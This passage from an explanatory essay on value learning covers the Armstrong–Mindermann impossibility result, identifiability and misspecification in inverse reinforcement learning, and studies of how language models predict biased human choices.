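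The bound concerns the worst case, and people act under worse-looking uncertainty all the time. A machine that was 99% sure that the person loved doughnuts would bring them and expect a regret of only 0.01. But it would have to get the 99% from somewhere. The probability of the observed policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p

The last term is how probable each planner was to begin with, and observing π can't supply it.

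### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever several theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, infinitely many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people would expect 10 next. The same principle might seem to rule out the theory that someone who eats doughnuts hates them and is anti-rational.

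Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They argue as follows:

1. A program that contains a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying p to R, which takes very little extra code. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that contains the policy can produce any of the three degenerate pairs, also with very little extra code. So none of these pairs is much more complex than the policy.
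3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long, and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100. So a description of the person as a weak-willed dieter can be at most 200 bits shorter than a description of them as an anti-rational doughnut-hater.

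A separate argument applies to the explanation that a sensible observer would give, whatever its length. Negate the planner and the reward function together, and the two minus signs cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A chess program makes the same moves whether it looks for the highest score for itself or the lowest score for its opponent, and switching between the two takes almost no code, because it only requires minus signs. In the same way, for every reasonable account of what someone wants, an account on which they want the exact opposite can fit the same behaviour and be about equally simple.

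These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are the simplest. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. A lead of 20 bits would therefore make the dieter explanation about a million times more probable than a rival, and a gap of up to 200 bits easily allows such a lead. The NIPS reviewer made a related complaint that the submitted version put no upper limit on the constants in its theorems.

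Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor picks the wrong explanation also depends on the reasonable pair being more complex than the degenerate ones, which they call a conjecture. They argue partly that a reasonable pair must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must include that difference, whereas an explanation that treats the doughnut-lover as rational has no biases to specify. They also point out that judgements of irrationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. And after thousands of years of argument about rationality, nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour.

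This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. Perhaps the brain stores wants in one place and pursues them by flawed methods in another. The shortest program for the person's behaviour might then contain the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs have to include some program for the policy, so they would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would correctly favour the reasonable pair. The theorems don't exclude this. Brains seem unlikely to divide so neatly, especially if people construct many of their preferences when asked, but the conjecture remains unproved.

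A different measure of simplicity might do better. It could, for example, also count a program's running time, since the doughnut-lover's planner has to check every action. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, because the person who wants nothing needs no more running time than the policy itself. But in a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considers it only suggestive about the other ways machine learning favours simple models.

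Simplicity also depends on the programming language. The theorem would be false in a language that encoded the reasonable pair as the single symbol "0" and made every other pair enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation and picking the largest number are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Some less contrived languages might also make the reasonable pair short. English speakers can describe the dieter in a few words because they already understand "tempted" and "gave in". But someone who designed a programming language with short words for temptation and regret would be putting their own ideas about human error into it, and the machine would have learned those ideas from the designer instead of the data.

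Occam's razor works well in physics, even though different physical theories can also make the same predictions. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but an engineer could use either one, so the choice doesn't matter. The choice matters a great deal when two accounts of someone's preferences make the same predictions, because one might lead a machine to bring the person doughnuts and the other to take them away.

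### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

Researchers already knew that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the person makes no mistakes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity. Most of it is easier to deal with than the ambiguity between wants and mistakes.

*Representational* ambiguity comes from the choice of units. An agent whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 will act exactly like one whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it makes no difference which of them the machine infers. (A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, since nothing the agent does could then be a mistake.)

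*Experimental* ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. If the path to the doughnut is also the shorter one, the walker may like doughnuts or dislike walking. A researcher can find out which by making that path longer. Amin and Singh prove that a learner free to design the environments needs only a small number of such experiments to recover the reward function as fully as possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which observing several experts who share one reward function is enough to do the same.

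All three papers assume that the observer knows the planner. In each, the agent either acts optimally or chooses with a known kind of random error. If the planner is unknown, observing the agent in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because a collection of environments is one large environment with many starting points, and the two-line proof still applies to it.

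Between these extremes, an observer might know everything about the planner except one number. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but discount the future at different, unknown rates. In its main tests, only the true discount rates could explain the experts' behaviour. But in a toy problem with only two experts, every pair of discount rates had its own reward function that fit the behaviour perfectly, and about 40% of these reward functions did badly on new tasks. So an observer can learn something about the planner from behaviour if they have already narrowed the possibilities far enough.

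### People who discount hyperbolically

Even a correct model of how a person plans may not be enough to infer what they want from their behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves this for people whose preferences change as rewards come closer, including those who discount hyperbolically.

In their example, someone can join a gym or go home. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home scores 0. The person divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

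What such a person does depends on how they deal with the conflict. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person joins, expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate build a version of the Boltzmann model for each type.

A Boltzmann chooser responds only to differences between the values of the available actions. If every action in some situation becomes better or worse by the same amount, and earlier rewards change to compensate, the behaviour stays the same. The gym shows why this matters. Here are two reward functions for a naive person:

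| | First reward function | Second reward function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Join | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| *Advantage of the plan to join and exercise, before joining* | 1 | 1 |
| *Advantage of exercising over going home, after joining* | −1 | −1 |
| *Total for joining and exercising, without discounting* | 13 | −2 |

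Both reward functions produce the same behaviour, with the same probability of each choice. Suppose the machine is meant to correct the person's impatience by giving every reward its full weight. Under the first reward function, the person should join the gym and exercise, and the machine should help them keep going. Under the second, they enjoy signing up but are miserable at the gym whatever they do there, so they should stay at home. Even if the machine watched the person forever in this environment, with a perfect model of how they discount future rewards, it could not determine which advice to give.

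Skalse and Abate study tasks that always end within a limited number of steps. They prove that in nearly all such environments, every reward function has a rival that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the exponential rate happens to match the person's own discount for the first step. The result holds for all three types of person. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a machine that only has to predict what the person will do in the same environment, but a machine meant to help them overcome their impatience needs to know which reward function is theirs.

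A different environment could still distinguish the two gym-goers. If they were offered a free pass instead of a membership, the one with the first reward function would usually take it, because the plan to exercise would then be worth 2. The one with the second would usually refuse, because the plan would be worth −13. But the machine can infer the reward function from this choice only if it already knows how the person discounts.

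### Evidence from speech and from the brain

People also say what they want. The smoker says "I want to quit", which seems to rule out the explanation that they love cigarettes and are smoking rationally.

Asking people what they want does not formally solve the problem, because a person's policy already includes what they say. A rational smoker might love cigarettes and also enjoy saying that they want to quit. Learning from that statement requires assuming that people are usually sincere about what they want and usually right about it. This assumption is reasonable and rules out many strange explanations, but it is only roughly true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

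Evidence about what happens inside a person's head can reveal what behaviour does not, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob could beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob, has judged from his manner that he holds the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, because one rewards her for winning and the other for losing.

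Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart by how she reached it. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are above 50%, and in the other she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below 50%. A machine that could read this procedure would be able to identify what she wanted. The theorem about policies doesn't rule this out, since it concerns only what people do.

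But the example works because the steps of Alice's procedure have names such as "estimate from cards", and neurons have no such labels. Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple device that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Anyone can read its whole program, but the program doesn't show what the device wants. It might still want to press the first button, so that flipping the switch was like forced brain surgery, or it might have wanted to press the second all along and been freed by the switch, or the switch might have changed its preferences. In a later exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model.

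Brain evidence could probably narrow the possibilities a lot. If a smoker's brain activity during planning consistently represented cigarettes as something to avoid, it would be strange to insist that they didn't want to quit. But someone would still have to decide that this kind of activity counts as a want and that a craving doesn't.

### Why people agree about one another's mistakes

A difficulty with this argument is that people infer each other's wants every day. Almost everyone would agree that the losing chess player wanted to win. If wants and mistakes are impossible to separate, it is hard to see how people do this.

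Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must be relying on "shared priors, beyond simplicity, that are not learned from observations". They call these *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which wants are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Examples include the assumptions that people rarely try to lose at chess and that a choice made in anger reveals less about someone than one made calmly.

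In *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, Armstrong suggests that people have similar assumptions because they evolved together, and that they are nearly the same compared with minds chosen at random. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it explains why people so often agree about what someone wants without supposing that anyone has inferred it from behaviour alone.

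He also describes how such assumptions get into software. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. Programmers choose some examples, train a network to recognise similar posts, label the clear cases among the results and correct the errors. They would use much the same process to recognise photographs of dogs, but whether something is a dog is a fairly objective matter. Clickbait is roughly what people will click on but wouldn't ultimately want to see, so every label is a judgement about which clicks are mistakes. Armstrong thinks programmers may reasonably use their own judgement, and may have no easy alternative. The risk is that they regard this as debugging and don't notice when their users would judge differently.

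Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who share an assumption will agree even if that assumption doesn't serve the person they are judging. People also agree most about easy cases, like the chess player. When researchers gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

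### How many assumptions are needed

Nobody in this debate denies that a machine needs some normative assumptions, but people disagree about how many it needs and how hard those assumptions are to write down.

One commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thinks a few obvious assumptions about preferences are enough. He picked up a knife in his kitchen one morning and could have made a sandwich or stabbed himself. He made the sandwich. If we assume he preferred this, we can rule out both the anti-rational explanation and the explanation that he wants nothing. He thinks a large collection of similar examples would exclude most of the harmful reward functions.

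Armstrong agrees that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but he thinks a vast number would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks anyone who kept adding examples until only the right one was left would in effect have written it by hand. He doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on inverse reinforcement learning, and describes his later work as an attempt to supply the missing assumptions. In *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* he says the key question is how much supervision a machine would need.

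The knife example shows that a few assumptions may well be enough to prevent disaster when the choice is between making a sandwich and stabbing someone, but it is less persuasive about the smoker. A natural generalisation is that people do better than chance at pursuing what they want. The smoker lights up on 95 mornings out of 100, which is much worse than chance at abstaining, so a machine that applied this assumption to each morning's choice would conclude that they want to smoke. To conclude that they want to abstain, the machine would need a more specific assumption about cravings, and somebody would have to decide when that assumption applies.

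*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero with experience. From this weak assumption, an observer can generally identify the person's preferred action in each situation and nothing else. If a diner gradually settles on soup, for example, the observer knows that they like soup best, but not whether they would choose salad or a sandwich when the soup runs out. The Boltzmann model allows the observer to estimate the whole reward function, because a person who errs in the way it describes will choose the second-best option more often than the third. But the paper points out that nobody could follow the model exactly without knowing the value of every action perfectly, so it poorly describes people with limited time and computing power.

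## What goes wrong when an AI assumes people are nearly rational

The Boltzmann model treats people's mistakes as random. If a person's mistakes mostly go in one direction, a machine that uses the model can infer the opposite of the truth.

Suppose someone chooses between a snack and a piece of fruit every afternoon, and takes the snack 70 times out of 100. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model infers that the snack is worth ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 more to them than the fruit. But suppose temptation adds 1.5 to how valuable the snack seems at the moment of choosing, without making it any more worth having. The snack's real advantage is then 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, so the person values the fruit more and would take it about 66 times out of 100 without the temptation. A machine that mistook the temptation for a preference would supply them with snacks instead.

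As with the smoker, neither more observations nor a different β would lead the machine to put the fruit ahead. The same weakness affects *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human judgements and then trains a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed β treats systematic bias as uniform noise.

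Whether the machine chooses wrongly depends on the size of the bias. If temptation added only 0.5, the person would really prefer the snack by 0.35. The machine would overestimate how much they liked it, but buying it would still be the right choice.

### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

The snack is a single choice with a single bias. To find out how much harm the wrong model does more generally, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied biases in people who plan several steps ahead. They started from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation to someone who plans perfectly:

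V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, and s′ is a situation that the action leads to with probability P. The reward for that step is r, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The equation defines the value of a situation as the expected immediate reward from the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next situation.

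For example, suppose a student can spend the evening working in a bar or studying. Working gives a reward of 5 and leads to a situation worth 5, while studying gives a reward of 2 and leads to a situation worth 10. With γ = 0.9, working is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 and studying is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so the student studies. A short-sighted student with γ = 0.3 goes to work, because working is then worth 6.5 and studying only 5.

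Chan and colleagues produced other biases by changing other parts of the equation:

| Part of the equation | Bias that results from changing it |
| --- | --- |
| The maximum over actions | Random errors, as in the Boltzmann model |
| The probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control over chance events |
| The reward r | Loss aversion |
| The sum of present and future reward | Judging an experience by its best moment |
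| The discount factor γ | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

The experiments used simulated people with each bias instead of real people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Inferring it would require the same assumptions that the experiments were testing.

The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations carried rewards, each with four possible values, which made 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The machine watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and updated its probability for each candidate. Its score was −ln(the probability it gave to the true reward function), so lower was better. A machine that learned nothing would give all 64 candidates equal probability and score 4.16.

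When the simulated people had other biases, a machine using the Boltzmann model could do worse than if it had made no inference at all, because a wrong model can make a machine confident in the wrong candidates. If the machine lowers the probability of the true candidate from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, its score rises to 6.9.

For example, in a small grid of squares, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because they don't see the larger one further off. The Boltzmann model doesn't account for this limited foresight, so a machine using it infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to the person as the distant one.

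The machine didn't need a perfect model to avoid such errors. In many cases it did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused looking only a few steps ahead with discounting the future steeply, which are both forms of short-sightedness.

### How mistakes can reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues also found that a machine with the correct model could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. After 30 steps, this was true for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion.

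The simplest case is random error. Someone who always picks the better of two options reveals which one they prefer but not by how much. If a person's errors instead follow the Boltzmann model, they err less often when the options differ more in value to them, so an observer who knows β can work out the size of that difference from how often the person errs.

Systematic errors can be informative too. In a driving simulation, a machine had to infer which of four reward functions a driver had from how they drove near two other cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars under all four, so the machine learned almost nothing. It scored 1.383, where lower is better and guessing scores 1.386. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but tried to overtake by going off the road if they cared enough. This difference lowered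 the score to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of a half instead of a quarter.

So short-sightedness doesn't have to hide what people want. But the machine learned from the short-sighted driver only because it had accurate information about how far ahead the driver planned. Chan and colleagues say that a machine needs a precise model of people's irrationality to gain from it in this way, though an approximate one is often enough to beat the Boltzmann model. Each of their simulated people also had only one bias, while real people have several, including some that nobody has yet described.

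### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out exactly when the wrong model is harmless. In their setup, the machine sees the person's whole policy, assumes the wrong planner, and infers a reward function that would have produced the same policy under that planner. They count the error as harmless if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to agree with the true one, either about which policies are best or about the ranking of all policies.

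| The machine assumes | When it is sure to find the best policies | When it is sure to rank all policies correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person is optimal | Only if the person takes all the best actions, and no others | Never |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | If the actions they take most often in each situation are exactly the best ones | Only if they really are Boltzmann-rational, though the machine can have the wrong β |

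The optimality model tolerates no error at all. The Boltzmann model tolerates a great deal if the machine only needs to know what is best. (The proof also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate think most sensible algorithms could do without this.)

Mistakes therefore don't have to be random to be harmless. A chess player might make the same blunder in 40% of games, always for the same reason, and the machine could still infer the right move if the player found it in the other 60%. The model fails when the person usually chooses something worse. The snack-eater does so on 70 afternoons in 100, and the smoker who wants to quit usually does too. The habits people most want help with are often like this.

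Ranking the other options is harder. Suppose a diner has soup at 60% of lunches, a sandwich at 30% and a salad at 10%. They like salad more than sandwiches, but choose sandwiches more often because they are next to the till. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks soup first but wrongly ranks sandwiches above salad, so a machine that relied on it would order a sandwich when the soup ran out.

The same paper proves that the standard models have no such guarantee if the machine has the wrong discount factor. Suppose an option brings a reward of 9,000 now and costs 10,000 one step later. Someone who discounts by a factor of 0.90 per step values it at 9,000 − 0.90 × 10,000 = 0, so they are as likely to take it as to leave it. A machine that assumes a factor of 0.91 would calculate that value as −100. To explain the person's indifference, it has to infer different rewards, such as 9,100 now instead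 of 9,000. It would then pass up something worth 9,050 to get them the reward that is actually worth 9,000.

### Whether a small error in the model stays small

In 2023 Skalse and Abate assumed that an almost correct discount factor would lead to almost correct conclusions, and left checking this for later. The assumption matters because no model of human behaviour will ever be perfect. If small errors in the model can ruin the inference, improving the model may not help much.

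*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people choose from a continuous range, an arbitrarily small error in a machine's model of how they choose can make it disastrously wrong about what they want. For example, a machine might see someone set a heating dial to a warm setting and infer that they like warmth. But perhaps they like the cold and have an odd fondness for that exact setting. If the favoured part of the dial is narrow enough, this habit hardly affects their behaviour overall, so a model that omits it is only slightly inaccurate. Yet the habit affects the one choice the machine has observed, which leads the machine to the wrong conclusion.

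Nobody expects people to have odd habits at exactly the points where a machine happens to look. Hong and colleagues therefore added a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it requires behaviour to respond smoothly to rewards, so that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

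The model's error is an average over the situations the person gets into, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error halves the bound.

The researchers tested this in simple grids and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. For one experiment, they recorded ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The machine had to infer where the player was trying to land. Its estimate kept improving as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect one towards one trained to imitate the ten people.

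They also simulated players who were still learning the game, with similar results. The Boltzmann model describes such players badly because their mistakes become rarer with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that β would have to keep growing to represent this.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish whether log-concavity usually holds, though Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two reward functions. A reward function that puts the snack 0.01 ahead is very close to one that puts the fruit 0.01 ahead, but the two lead to opposite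 choices.

Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if their rankings are exactly reversed. They prove that any difference between the machine's discount factor and the person's, however small, leads to an error of about 0.5 or more for some reward functions. The same is true if the machine is slightly wrong about what the person expects their actions to lead to. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that this second result should apply to a very wide range of models.

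They also prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can almost reverse the inferred ranking. With β = 1, someone who values the snack 0.01 more than the fruit takes the snack 50.25% of the time, and someone who values the fruit 0.01 more takes the snack 49.75% of the time. A machine that confuses these two people gets the preference backwards. However, the person loses only 0.01 in value each time, and the scale does not account for how much is at stake.

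The results about discount factors are more worrying because the stakes can be large, but they are compatible with the more hopeful result. In the example of the 9,000 and the 10,000, the machine's error of 100 is the gap between the discount factors (0.01) multiplied by the later cost (10,000). For fixed rewards, a smaller gap means a smaller error, as Hong and colleagues found. Their bound for short-sighted people also grows with the size of the largest reward. Skalse and Abate, however, allow any reward function, including ones with enormous gains and losses that almost cancel out.

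Which result matters more in practice depends on how often people's real preferences involve huge rewards that nearly cancel. Choosing lunch probably doesn't, but taking out a loan or starting a degree might, and a machine should be least confident about what someone wants in such cases. Even the hopeful bound is weak for people who plan far ahead. It divides by (1 − γ) twice, once for the person's discount factor and once for the machine's, so if both are about 0.99, the gap between them is multiplied by about 10,000.

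### What language models assume about people

An AI assistant built on a language model usually has no explicit formula for human error. It has learned to predict and interpret people from text and later training. Researchers can find out what it has learned about people by asking it to predict people's choices.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 predict people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The study used 9,831 of these choices, each already answered by at least 15 people. It compared the models' predictions with what people chose and with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value.

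People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value. Reasoning made GPT-4 Turbo's predictions much more rational but only slightly more accurate. Their correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93, and their correlation with people's choices rose from 0.60 to 0.64. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to the human participants' choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose instead of what people would choose.

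Expected value is a narrow standard of rationality, since someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 may simply dislike risk. But a machine that assumes everyone maximizes expected value will misread that person whether or not their caution is a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite inference, from choices to preferences. The language models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and judged how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier experiment. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that assumes the chooser is rational apart from some noise. People, too, seem to interpret others as more rational than they are.

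This makes the error hard to notice. If an assistant sees someone take the snack and concludes that they like snacks, most people would find that sensible, so asking users whether the assistant understands people would not reliably reveal the problem.

### Newer models and the opposite error

Liu and colleagues ran the preference experiment in the spring of 2024, and newer models choose even more rationally when they face gambles themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took 99% of the gambles whose expected value was higher than a sure amount and 3% of those whose expected value was lower. The figures were 97% and 6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 97% and 9% for Grok 4.3, and 84% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The older GPT-4o mini took 83% of the better gambles but also 54% of the worse ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) similarly found that models that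 reason before they answer choose more rationally than models that don't.

However, newer models are irrational in some settings. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a choice between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat rather than a practical purchase. People's choices shift in the same direction. But according to the theory of human choice that the study tested, a treat should also make people care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers could measure these changes, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both.

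These studies test what models choose, which may differ from what they predict people will choose. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested such predictions directly. They recruited 1,648 people to talk to a chatbot, which first asked either a few easy questions or a series of demanding ones and then presented one of six decisions. Three of the decisions tested framing effects, and the other three tested *status quo bias*, a tendency to favour whichever option is described as the current one. For example, some participants imagined being a professor at College A who could stay or move to College B, while others imagined having no current job and choosing between the two colleges.

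The researchers then gave language models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to answer as that person. With six decisions and two kinds of conversation, there were 12 cases in which people might or might not show a bias. In fact they showed one in six of the cases. The table gives the number of cases in which each model was right about whether there would be a bias, under three instructions:

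| Model | "You are a participant" | Answer naturally, as a human | Be highly prone to biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Always predicting a bias would have given six correct answers. GPT-5 scored lower than that under the first two instructions, and lower than the older GPT-4.1.

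Even GPT-4.1 greatly overstated most of the biases. Pilli and Nallur measured them with Cohen's h, which compares two percentages on a scale from 0 to about 3.14. After the easy conversation, describing one college as the current employer had an effect of 0.46 on people, roughly the difference between 50% and 72% of them choosing it. In GPT-4.1's predictions the effect was 2.78, roughly the difference between 3% and 100%. Part of the exaggeration may have arisen because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, which could turn a slight lean towards one option into a unanimous choice.

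GPT-4.1 also predicted individuals poorly. Given the full conversation, it predicted 48% of people correctly in one framing problem and 76% in an investment problem. Its accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text, so it was probably predicting a typical participant more than each individual.

An assistant could therefore go wrong by assuming too little bias or too much. If it expects people to be rational, it will treat the snack-eater's temptation as a preference. If it expects too much bias, it might decide that a professor who is happy at College A is staying out of inertia, and keep suggesting that they leave.

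### Why training a helpful assistant can make predictions worse

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, much of it written by people about what people do, and then train it further to be a helpful assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their assistant versions at predicting 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers think this is because the later training rewards answers people approve of, such as fair and cooperative ones, whereas real players also bluff and retaliate.

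The assistant versions predicted people better in single-round games and in choices between gambles, where they came out ahead by about 2.2 to 1. So the further training doesn't always make a model worse at predicting people, and may even help where people behave roughly as textbooks recommend.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general decline. On a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, further training made Qwen, Llama and Olmo models worse at predicting people in every area examined. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But it was larger in newer models, rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better. Telling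 the models a participant's age, nationality and other details barely changed how well they predicted that individual.

The two studies may have reached different conclusions about gambles partly because they measured accuracy differently. Shapira and colleagues used correlations, which don't penalise a model for overconfidence, while Binz and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to each response, which does.

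Further training can also improve predictions if that is its purpose. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices from earlier experiments. On tasks outside its training data, it predicted people's choices better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. A model like this could help an assistant anticipate what people will do, but predicting that someone will take the snack doesn't show how much of its appeal is temptation.

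## Inferring preferences and biases together

A machine can estimate how much of a snack's appeal is temptation by inferring temptation and preference together, but it needs to see choices that temptation affects to different degrees. Suppose the person who takes the snack on 70 of 100 afternoons also orders food a week ahead and picks fruit in 66 of 100 orders. With β = 1, the snack's inferred appeal is 0.85 higher than the fruit's in the afternoon choices and 0.66 lower in the orders. If temptation works only when the snack is within reach, it must add about 1.5 to the snack's appeal in the afternoon, and the person prefers fruit.

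But the same choices fit another explanation. Perhaps the person prefers the snack but underestimates a week ahead how much they will want it, so the orders are the mistake. The choices show a shift of 1.5 between the two settings, but the machine's designer has to decide which setting reveals the preference. That decision is a normative assumption, and every method of joint inference contains one.

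The general method has four steps:

1. Write a planner with adjustable parts, such as what the person wants, what they believe and how steeply they discount the future.
2. Give every combination of settings a prior probability.
3. Work out how probable each combination makes the observed choices.
4. Multiply the two probabilities, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols,

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(choices | θ) × P(θ)

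where θ is one complete combination of wants, beliefs and biases. The probability that the person prefers fruit is the total for all the combinations in which they do. The machine therefore doesn't have to settle on one bias before it can help, because several explanations may agree about the preference.

### The walk past the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues applied this method to simulated people looking for lunch in a small town. The unknowns were how much a person valued each restaurant, what they believed about which ones were open, how steeply they discounted, how randomly they chose, and whether they foresaw their own changes of mind. The planner is a Boltzmann chooser who discounts hyperbolically:

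P(a) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in situation s. The delay d is how many steps ahead the person is imagining, so d is 0 when they actually choose. The parameter k sets how steeply they discount. The last term is the expected value of everything that follows, given the next situation s′ and the action a′ that the person expects to take there.

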